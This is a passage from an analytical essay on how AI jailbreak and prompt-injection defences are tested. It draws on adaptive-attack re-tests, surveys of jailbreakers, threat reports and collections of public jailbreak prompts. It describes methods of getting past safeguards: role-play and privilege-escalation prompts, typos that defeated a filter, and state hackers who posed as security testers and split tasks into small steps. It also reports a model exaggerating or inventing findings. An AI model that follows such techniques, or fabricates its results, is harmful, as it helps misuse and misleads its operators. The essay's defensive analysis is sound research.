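| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95 per cent for MELON |

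Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2 per cent, but it rose to 96 per cent in the re-test.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the contestants succeeded every time, even though they had limited information about their targets.

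The contestants' 100 per cent is a collective score, so it is weak evidence of what a typical contestant could do. If 500 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, so the group could score 100 per cent even if nearly everyone in it failed.

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed mainly against jailbreaks, and the re-test reached attack success rates of 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. The designers of RPO, the defence from *Robust Prompt Optimization*, had assumed an adversary free to choose among jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their figures to compare defences, because they tested each defence differently.

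Defences have also failed in other re-tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites researchers who broke both released Circuit Breakers models 100 per cent of the time with only three changes to the attack in the original evaluation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study of eight defences against prompt injection, each of which failed more than half the time against adaptive attacks.

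The best objection to testing against the strongest attacker is that a weak attack may accurately model a weak attacker. If most people who misuse chatbots copy prompts from forums, a test with copied prompts measures how often most of them succeed. Describing that result as robustness in general would be a mistake. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, though a determined attacker gets past them.

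How much this objection matters depends on how the weak test differs from the strong one. With logit pairing, one difference was a setting that anyone running the code could change, so a defender could hardly count on attackers to leave it alone. The contest involved 500 people, so it is less relevant to a teenager working alone with a copied prompt.

### Defences that depend on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this idea, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs's principle, to machine learning. They tell testers to assume that the attacker knows the defence, even when the attacker can't see inside the model. They regard stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. Carlini and David Wagner once tested defences against such an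 attacker, but their purpose was to show that some defences failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage other researchers from citing the test as a precedent.

A defender may still keep some things secret, as users of a cipher keep the key secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily and that an attacker be unable to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each query can meet both conditions. The patched model's list of blocked tricks fails the second, because an attacker can find out what it contains by trying the tricks.

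Attacks on MELON provide a rare measurement of how much secrecy protects a defence. MELON looks for signs of prompt injection by running the model a second time with a hidden prompt. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the second run and 95 per cent of the time with that knowledge. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is far less protection than MELON appeared to offer.

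Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers, though, and does not describe what attackers know. Most people who want a scam letter from a chatbot have presumably never read a paper about its classifiers. A developer estimating how many of them succeed this month should count the protection that secrecy currently gives. That estimate becomes unreliable once the secret is out, and the developer may not find out when that happens, so a test against the strongest attacker is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the safeguard next year.

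Deployed chatbots also differ from published ciphers in that the company can change the safeguards quickly, which lets it replace a secret that has leaked. But Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, which leaves researchers unable to check whether an earlier result still applies.

### One bound for every weaker attacker

If a tester could show that the strongest attacker succeeds with probability at most B, everyone else in the threat model would also succeed with probability at most B. The population-weighted measure would be below B too, whatever the weights:

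Σ w(a) s(a) ≤ max s(a) ≤ B

This holds because the weights add up to 1, and an average can't exceed its largest value. If B were 1 per cent, a developer would not need to know whether most attackers are amateurs or professional criminals. This is the most attractive argument for worst-case testing, because information about real attackers is hard to get.

Total harm still depends on how many attackers there are and how much harm each success does. When B is 1 per cent, a thousand attackers produce at most ten successes on average, while a million could produce 10,000.

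Here, a "weaker" attacker is one whose options are a subset of the strongest attacker's, so the bound doesn't cover everyone with less skill. Gilmer and colleagues needed very little skill to draw random lines across handwritten digits, but the lines broke the size limit, so no result about the strongest attacker within that limit applied to them.

Another difficulty is that testers see only the best attack they found, not the true maximum. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* calls the result of a strong white-box test, in which the attacker sees the model's parameters, a conservative estimate for attackers who know less. That is reasonable when the tester's attack is close to the best possible one. In the contest, however, people with limited information beat an automated search. Someone who relied on the search alone would have concluded that about a third of those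 tests were safe.

Rando and colleagues explain why this gap is harder to close for language models than for images. An image can change by tiny amounts, so a program can measure which changes increase the classifier's error and keep going in that direction. Such programs outperformed people and reliably found very strong attacks. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an automated search for the best prompt is often close to random guessing. Testers therefore depend on skilled people, who are expensive and vary in ability.

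Attacks on language models are also harder to score than attacks on classifiers, because a classifier's label is either right or wrong, while harmful help has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. Using another language model as the judge can also overstate how well some defences work. If a developer adds an output filter that resembles the judge, the filter blocks most of the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. The defence then scores almost perfectly, although harmful answers that the judge misses may still get through.

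For images, researchers can sometimes prove a bound instead of estimating it, though Carlini and colleagues caution that the proof usually covers only the images tested. Rando and colleagues see little hope of comparable guarantees against jailbreaks, because nobody has a formal definition of the harm or a meaningful limit on the attacks. A claim of worst-case robustness for a chatbot therefore means that capable people tried to break it and failed. The difficulty of judging harm is not a reason to prefer tests with realistic attackers, because harm has to be judged in those tests too.

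The most damaging objection to the covering argument is that the bound is useless when every system fails. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If the strongest attacker succeeds with probability 1, the formula shows only that the average lies between 0 and 1. The patched model and a model with no safeguards would get the same score.

Failing a worst-case test was more informative in research on image classifiers than it is in jailbreak testing. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that can't withstand small changes to an image will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, because they have more freedom. In jailbreak testing, the strongest attacker usually has more skill, time and information than real users. Passing such a test is therefore reassuring, but failing it reveals little about what the average user with bad intentions could do.

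### Comparing systems that fail

Some defences have survived strong tests, so such tests can give different systems different scores. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make systems disclose protected information in campaigns of 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, although the strongest held out for 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the system's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

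If those attacks were independent and equally likely to work, zero leaks in 15,000 would imply a leak rate below about 0.02 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This figure does not cover a cleverer attacker with a new method. The filter's task was probably also easier than a jailbreak filter's, since looking for a known secret is simpler than recognising every useful step towards a weapon.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a program outside the model that uses fixed rules to decide which actions an AI agent may take. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time.

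That last figure seems to favor Progent, but it may also mean the adaptive attack was too weak. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to check that adaptive attacks do better than any others, and this one did worse than the standard attacks. Both rates are low, so the difference could be chance. Narisetty and colleagues present the result as one small data point from a weak model and a single handmade attack, and say a stronger attack remains to be tried.

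It is unclear how far either success carries over to misuse. A rule can stop an agent from sending money to a stranger, regardless of any hidden instructions. When a user asks a chatbot for weapon instructions, the answer itself is harmful, so rules about actions don't help.

Limiting the number of attempts also lets testers distinguish between systems that would all fail eventually. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred, so the model apparently resisted some attacks far better than others. Another model might also fail eventually but only after many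 more attempts, and a single success rate for attackers with unlimited attempts would not show the difference.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence worked and deliberately didn't measure how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of work on a cluster of ordinary chips shouldn't be called secure in the way that a good cipher is. That seems like the right use of "secure", but most scammers might not spend a day on a cluster to get a scam letter.

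### The effect on other users and other attacks

Rando and colleagues point out that a developer can get a perfect score against any jailbreaker by refusing every request, so a robustness score means little without a measure of usefulness. Carlini and colleagues likewise require researchers to report accuracy on ordinary inputs. They accept that any loss of accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very rare and the mistakes attackers cause do little harm.

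Defences can also burden ordinary users in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that many jailbreak defences require expensive retraining or several extra runs of a model for each question, which makes answers slower and more costly for everyone. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors they tested could not catch well-disguised attacks without wrongly flagging many more harmless inputs. These drawbacks are a reason to choose defences carefully, but they don't show that a weaker test would measure the defences more accurately.

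A worst-case score also gives developers little reason to deal with common attacks. Suppose a system has 1,000 attackers: 990 who copy prompts and ten experts who always succeed. A patch reduces the copiers' success rate from 90 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected number of successful attackers falls from 901 to about 20, yet the worst-case score stays at 100 per cent. A developer judged only on that score would get no credit for preventing nearly 98 per cent of the successes.

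Carlini and colleagues consider protection against non-adaptive attackers necessary, though not sufficient. A tester could apply the worst-case method to each group of attackers separately, finding the best that a copier can do, then the best that a professional criminal can do, and so on. This would show the benefit of the patch and still guard against weak tests, but the tester would need to know which groups exist and what their members can do.

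## Who attacks AI systems, with what skill and why

Realistic attackers include government hackers who use chatbots, as well as the amateurs with copied prompts whom people often have in mind when they ask for tests with "realistic" attackers. The word "realistic" combines skill, motive, resources (money, staff, computers and accounts) and persistence after failure, which can vary independently. For example, a bored programmer may be very good at breaking chatbots and do it every weekend without ever using the answers, while a spy agency with a large budget may paste in a prompt from a forum because it takes ten seconds.

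In the earlier formulas, an attacker's skill, resources and persistence mostly affect s(a), the chance of success, while motive mostly affects h(a), the harm that follows. Skill includes both getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse and knowing what to do with the answer. Jailbreak tests mostly measure the first ability, and trials in which novices attempt biology tasks measure the second.

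### Attacks on machine learning before chatbots

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for records of what attackers had done, whereas Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned about what attackers would do. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most increase a classifier's error, and most of the strong attacks on image classifiers use it. Apruzzese's team included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton. They considered Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 paper the closest to their own, but thought it focused too much on images and on work that was nearly five years old.

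Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages.

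This sample could easily miss a very good attack. The experts saw only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a skilled attacker would try to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence. The team's slides end with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)," referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Facebook's defences against spam show why skill at fooling a classifier may not help an attacker much. A post has to pass through several layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different posts to see which get through. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few posts reach. The system combines the results of several layers and acts after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell why a post was caught. The spammer may therefore gain more from extra accounts and patience than from a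 better algorithm.

A 2021 contest provides some evidence on persistence. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners may have saved queries by spending more time, although the order of submission doesn't show how many hours anyone worked. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, and by that measure the winning attack took less effort even if it took weeks longer. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

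Attackers also need access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an outsider normally can't see what an intrusion detector decides. Attackers can change their network traffic at random, but they get no feedback and the results are inconsistent. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients, so it doesn't add independent evidence for that claim.

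In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems at work about who could see or change their models and data. Each of the six kinds of attack they considered was possible against some of these systems. However, research papers often gave attackers more access than the companies did, such as more queries or control over a larger share of the training data. Companies generally either let people send inputs to a model and see its outputs, or allowed neither. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional networks, so the survey's exact proportions may not hold for the whole industry.

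Some practitioners doubt that attackers exist at all. In the talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse reported that practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant cited controls on data access, the way they used the model, and doubt about the attacker. Their doubt is weak evidence that attackers don't exist, because a company that doesn't believe in attackers probably isn't looking for them. Published incidents do little to settle the matter. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al.) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many came from a failure to follow standard security and privacy practice. The public accounts left out so much about the companies and their systems that nobody could study the attackers' motives properly.

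These findings apply only partly to chatbots. The public can send a chatbot any prompt and read the reply, so attackers don't face the barrier that protects an intrusion detector. They also need much less technical skill, since they can work in ordinary language. The number of attacks then depends more on how many people want to attack and what they expect to gain.

### Why many possible attacks stay rare

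In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have poor passwords and careless habits. If attackers always found the weakest point, far more people would be victims. They argue that someone who attacks a million people at once needs the attack to be profitable on average. A few people use their dog's name as their bank password, but learning the names of a million dogs would cost more than those people's accounts are worth.

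Suppose it costs £2 of labour to learn each name, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields £500. The expected return is 50p per person, so the attacker loses an average of £1.50 on each person they research. Some accounts would be very profitable, but the attacker can't tell in advance which ones. If a language model reduces the cost of finding a name to 10p, the same attack makes an average of 40p per person. It is now worth running on everyone, even though attackers are no more skilled or malicious than before.

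The argument applies to people who want money from many strangers. It applies poorly to someone obsessed with one former partner, or a government that wants one ministry's files, because these attackers care about a particular victim and may accept a large financial loss. It also does not apply to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

Costs can explain why criminals ignore a method that impresses researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, on why adversarial examples weren't a priority there. He said that criminals spend less on computing an adversarial example than on engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious signature, and that plenty of simpler attacks already got past detection.

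Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, applied similar reasoning to companies and advised most of them against building hardened models. They sorted attacks by whether someone could carry them out in practice and whether an easier remedy existed. A fraud detector that deals with the public needs more protection than an internal model, and few people would bother to steal a model trained entirely on public data.

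The real cases that Raff and colleagues describe involve little technical skill. Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues also attribute Google's labelling of two Black people as "gorillas" to ordinary people looking for flaws, though it looks more like an accident that a user discovered. They found no real-world attacks documented in a survey of attacks on recommendation systems, and no malicious real-world cases in a survey of poisoning, in which attackers tamper with training data. Companies may not notice such attacks or may keep quiet about them, so the true number is probably higher than the published one.

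Raff and colleagues also explain how motive changes the harm from the same mistake. If a model wrongly approves a loan to an honest person, the lender may get the money back, through the courts if necessary. But a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. They think the cost could differ by orders of magnitude.

### People who jailbreak chatbots for fun

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023, *Summon a Demon and Bind it*) interviewed 28 of the people involved. They started with those most active in public discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a person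 who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

The interviews totalled 1,603 minutes of video and averaged about 57 minutes. After the first one, the researchers asked participants to attack a model live while explaining what they were doing. They labelled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels until new interviews added little. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and described the activity as manual, cooperative and non-malicious. Curiosity and fun were the main motives, and some participants also worried about the harm these models might do.

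The study is much better evidence of how skilled hobbyists work than of how common they are, and it doesn't show that jailbreakers in general mean no harm. The researchers looked for people who openly published their work, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid a recorded video call. The group was unrepresentative in other ways too. For example, only four of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part.

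Attackers with harmless motives can also cause harm. Inie and colleagues recall Robert Tappan Morris, who released a program in 1988 to see whether it could be done and brought down the early internet. A hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak passes on some of their skill to anyone who can copy and paste. Within hours of a major model release, people were posting ways to break it, and a few enthusiasts kept collections that became public resources. Developers also used these collections to fix the weaknesses. The hobbyists may never ask for anything dangerous themselves, but their collections raise s(a) for people who will.

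Beginners can also devise their own jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yu and others, in which 92 people with different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People with no computing background or special knowledge of the models could do it effectively. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, so skill seems to have helped, though it wasn't necessary. Models have changed a lot since then, and AISI's experts now need hours to jailbreak them for some requests, so this result may no longer hold for the best-protected topics.

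*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed ordinary users to estimate how many try to jailbreak chatbots. In June and July 2024, the researchers contacted 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of the weekly users gave usable answers to the full questionnaire. The researchers expected many people to jailbreak a chatbot without calling it that, so they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it produce the answer anyway.

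| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one refusal | 351 |
| Tried once to get past a refusal | 114 |
| Tried several times | 117 |

The 231 people who tried are 25.5 per cent of the 906. Grosse and Ebert also give 28 per cent, apparently because they left out 72 people with no reported answer about refusals. About two thirds of those who remembered a refusal had tried to get past it. If the people who dropped out resemble those who stayed, roughly 9 per cent of UK adults were weekly users and occasional jailbreakers in this sense.

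Respondents could give several reasons. Of those who tried, 129 were exploring what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 were after specific information. This last reason covers a lot of innocent behaviour, even though it sounds the most like misuse. One person wanted help with a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an acceptable request.

Men were more likely to report an attempt, as were people who considered themselves good with chatbots, but no characteristic in the statistical model was a significant predictor. The survey relied on people's memories and counted a single rephrased question as a jailbreak. The 25.5 per cent also covers attempts, some of which presumably failed. Criminals might have lied even in an anonymous survey.

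The figure is still useful because it shows how little a jailbreak attempt reveals about motive. Suppose one weekly user in 10,000 wants help with a serious crime, and every such user tries to get past a refusal. If a quarter of all weekly users try at some point, only one in 2,500 of those who try is a criminal. A developer who treated every attempt as an attack would mostly be counting curious people and annoyed customers, with very few criminals among them. Banning everyone who tried would punish about 2,500 people for each criminal caught, and the criminal could open another account.

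### Criminals and spies

The companies that run chatbots can see more of what malicious users do, and several publish reports about accounts they have closed. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes how state-backed hackers used Gemini. The hackers mostly wanted help with ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code. When Gemini refused, they tended to rephrase the request or paste in a jailbreak from the internet, and Google reported that these attempts failed. These groups had money, staff and a serious motive, but they put little skill or persistence into jailbreaking. They may not have needed to, because they could do the work themselves or use another tool.

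By November 2025, Google had described attackers who gave Gemini false reasons for their requests. After Gemini refused a more direct request, one group that Google linked to China pretended to be taking part in a hacking competition. Such lies require no knowledge of machine learning, and a benchmark of technical tricks may not include them.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, covert influence operations and hackers. OpenAI thought most were using AI to speed up methods they already had. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a commercial influence operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. The operators wanted many persuasive comments, and hardly any would have looked dangerous on its own, so a test of whether a model refuses a single harmful request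 would detect little of this misuse.

Two cases in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report show how a model can replace an attacker's skill or staff. In one, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money to keep it private. In the other, someone who apparently couldn't have built working ransomware unaided made it with Claude's help and sold it for $400 to $1,200. A threat model limited to competent programmers would have excluded both the seller and the buyers, who needed even less skill.

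The best-known case so far is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The operators got around refusals by posing as legitimate security testers and dividing the attack into steps that each looked routine. They relied mainly on standard, publicly available hacking tools. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the operators had to check its work.

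The group GTG-1002 had resources and persistence, and it built a system that could run many tasks with little supervision. But it got around refusals with much less sophisticated methods than the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed, so its case doesn't prove that tests should assume the strongest attacker. A realistic test of this threat would give the tester a plausible cover story, an agent with tools and a long series of small tasks. A cleverer jailbreak prompt wouldn't bring the test much closer to what the group did.

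All these reports are limited because they cover only people whom the companies caught. If a company faced 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and caught half of the careless group but only 5 per cent of the careful group, its records would contain 50 careless attackers and five careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up about 91 per cent of the known cases but only half of all attackers. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and a report about a foiled attack is good publicity. The companies know even less about people who gave up on a protected chatbot and downloaded an open model, because those people can run it on their own computers without anyone watching.

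Threat reports can establish that a kind of attacker exists, but they are poor evidence that other kinds don't, because they cover only attackers a company caught. Real attackers have managed to do at least what these reports describe. Collections of real jailbreak prompts may include people whom no company ever caught, but they usually don't show who wrote the prompts or why.

### A few attackers can make most of the attacks

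A count of attackers doesn't show how active each one is. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. One skill, presented as a calculator, secretly gave its publisher control of the user's computer. Users install these packages in good faith, so they are the targets of the attack rather than people misusing the AI. Unlike jailbreakers, the attackers don't have to get past a refusal, so the study's numbers can't be applied directly to jailbreaking, but they are a rare measurement of how attacks are distributed among attackers.

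Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords to see whether the skills would steal them. Two researchers then examined the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. About 85 of these (54.1 per cent) came from a single actor, who repeatedly copied a template and impersonated well-known brands.

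The one actor's share might have been different if the researchers had found every malicious skill. They rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and concluded that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed skills would include about 78 missed attacks, bringing the total to 235. The actor's share would then be about 36 per cent if none of the missed skills were theirs and 69 per cent if all of them were. The range could be wider, because most of the rechecked skills also contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the 60-second test. Copies of a template are also probably easier to find than one-off attacks, which would inflate the actor's apparent share.

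The researchers rated 15.9 per cent of the confirmed skills as basic, 77.7 per cent as intermediate and 6.4 per cent as advanced, according to how many techniques each skill combined and how well it hid them. These percentages don't show that 77.7 per cent of attackers had intermediate ability, because a single publisher who released many skills can inflate a level's share.

Liu and colleagues also cite GTG-1002 as a group that attacked through agent skills. This seems to be a mistake, because they say skills were added to Claude Code in October 2025, the month after Anthropic detected the group's campaign.

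Counting attackers can give a very different result from counting attacks. If each of the other 72 confirmed skills came from a different person, the prolific actor would be one of 73 attackers, or 1.4 per cent of the population, but would have produced 54.1 per cent of the attacks. Whether the defence stopped this person would hardly affect a population-weighted measure but would mostly determine one weighted by attempts.

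The second measure is more useful to a registry that wants to protect its users, because stopping one publisher could remove half the known problem. For biological weapons, the most active attacker may matter much less than someone who makes a single careful attempt. The total number of blocked attempts doesn't show whether one person or many made them, so a developer also needs to record the number of people.

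## Jailbreak prompts collected from real users

Outsiders can read the jailbreaks that people post online, though they can't see the accounts that AI companies ban. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The title refers to DAN, a character that users told ChatGPT to play in many early jailbreaks.

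The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers (group chats) on the messaging service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers mostly relied on the labels users gave their own posts, such as a "Jailbreak" tag. To check the labels, three people independently sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts and agreed almost every time.

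The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 over 250 days. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of these people were amateurs. That seems fair for the people who posted jailbreaks, but the collection contains almost nothing about people who copied them. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts, about 1.4 per cent of the membership, supplied all the jailbreaks collected there. The data don't show how many of the other members used what they read.

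### How jailbreaks spread

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities" of similar prompts. For every pair of prompts, they calculated the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and converted it into a similarity score. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then used the Louvain algorithm to find clusters with many links inside them and few links to other clusters.

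About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, which were shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 larger communities averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The community with the original DAN prompt lasted 276 days, and one with more elaborate prompts lasted 280. These periods run from the first posting of any variant to the last, so a particular prompt may have stopped working long before people stopped sharing variants of it.

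New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer who watched only the websites would have seen them about three weeks late. Prompts from one community, "Anarchy", took much longer, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Its users on Discord had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

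The 23-day average may not have held after 2023. From September 2023, more than three quarters of newly shared jailbreaks came from websites, and two of the larger communities appeared only on the website FlowGPT.

### Success rates in 2023

To find out whether the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and checked the questions by hand. They combined these 390 questions with five prompts from each of the 11 larger communities and asked everything five times:

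13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250

A response counted as a success if it answered the question. For a question about building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), an explanation of what a botnet is did not count.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
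| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because models freely answered some of the 13 kinds of request. ChatGPT answered 96.7 per cent of plain questions about political lobbying but only 5.3 per cent of those about illegal activity. With an average jailbreak, the rate for illegal activity rose to 51.7 per cent, while the rate for lobbying fell to 89.6 per cent. Some jailbreaks interfered with the request. In one case, ChatGPT was playing a sexual character and declined to write campaign emails because that wasn't the character's purpose.

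Popularity was a poor guide to how well a jailbreak worked. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities on ChatGPT. These prompts had an average success rate of 64.4 per cent, only slightly below the 68.5 per cent for prompts from the larger communities, and 16 of them worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A tester who used only the most widely shared jailbreaks would have missed these.

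All of these success rates are history. Even during the study, the rates for ChatGPT changed dramatically from one version of GPT-3.5 to another:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The November version is a real example of the patched model. Asking a prohibited question plainly worked four times as often as asking it with a jailbreak. When the researchers added the blocked jailbreaks before a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 equals, the model still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. Random typos in 5 per cent of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3 to 38.8 per cent, so the safeguard apparently depended a good deal on exact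 wording.

There is less evidence about how well public jailbreaks work against newer models. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. In 2023, by contrast, the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT worked on all six models that Shen and colleagues tested. FAR.AI's 2026 test of reworded public methods found universal jailbreaks for only two of its four models. Whether a public method works now seems to depend heavily on the model.

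### What simple prompts reveal about skill

Most early jailbreaks asked the model to pretend. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, one of the websites that Shen and colleagues also used. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently and then settled their differences. They found ten patterns of three types, and a prompt could belong to more than one type:

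- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, for instance by giving the model a character to play. It appeared in 97.44 per cent of the prompts, or 76 of the 78.
- Privilege escalation claims that the rules no longer apply, often by announcing a special mode. It appeared in about 18 per cent.
- Attention shifting turns the question into a different task, such as translation or predicting what a program will print. It appeared in about 6 per cent.

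Liu and colleagues thought pretending was common because it is easy, whereas a prompt that uses translation, for example, requires two languages. They tested every prompt on 40 questions, five times each, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their text gives GPT-4's success rate as 87.2 per cent, but this appears to be a mistake, because the counts in their results give 87.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6 per cent for GPT-4. Both figures include requests about political campaigning and government decisions, which neither model ever refused. Without those requests, the rates are 82.9 and 66.1 per cent, though all of these figures are now out of date.

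The 97.44 per cent figure comes from the first few months of one website, JailbreakChat. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site collected universal jailbreaks. It vetted submissions briefly, let users vote on whether they worked and displayed the most popular first. Someone who made up a story to get one particular answer had no universal jailbreak to submit, even though the story was also a form of pretending.

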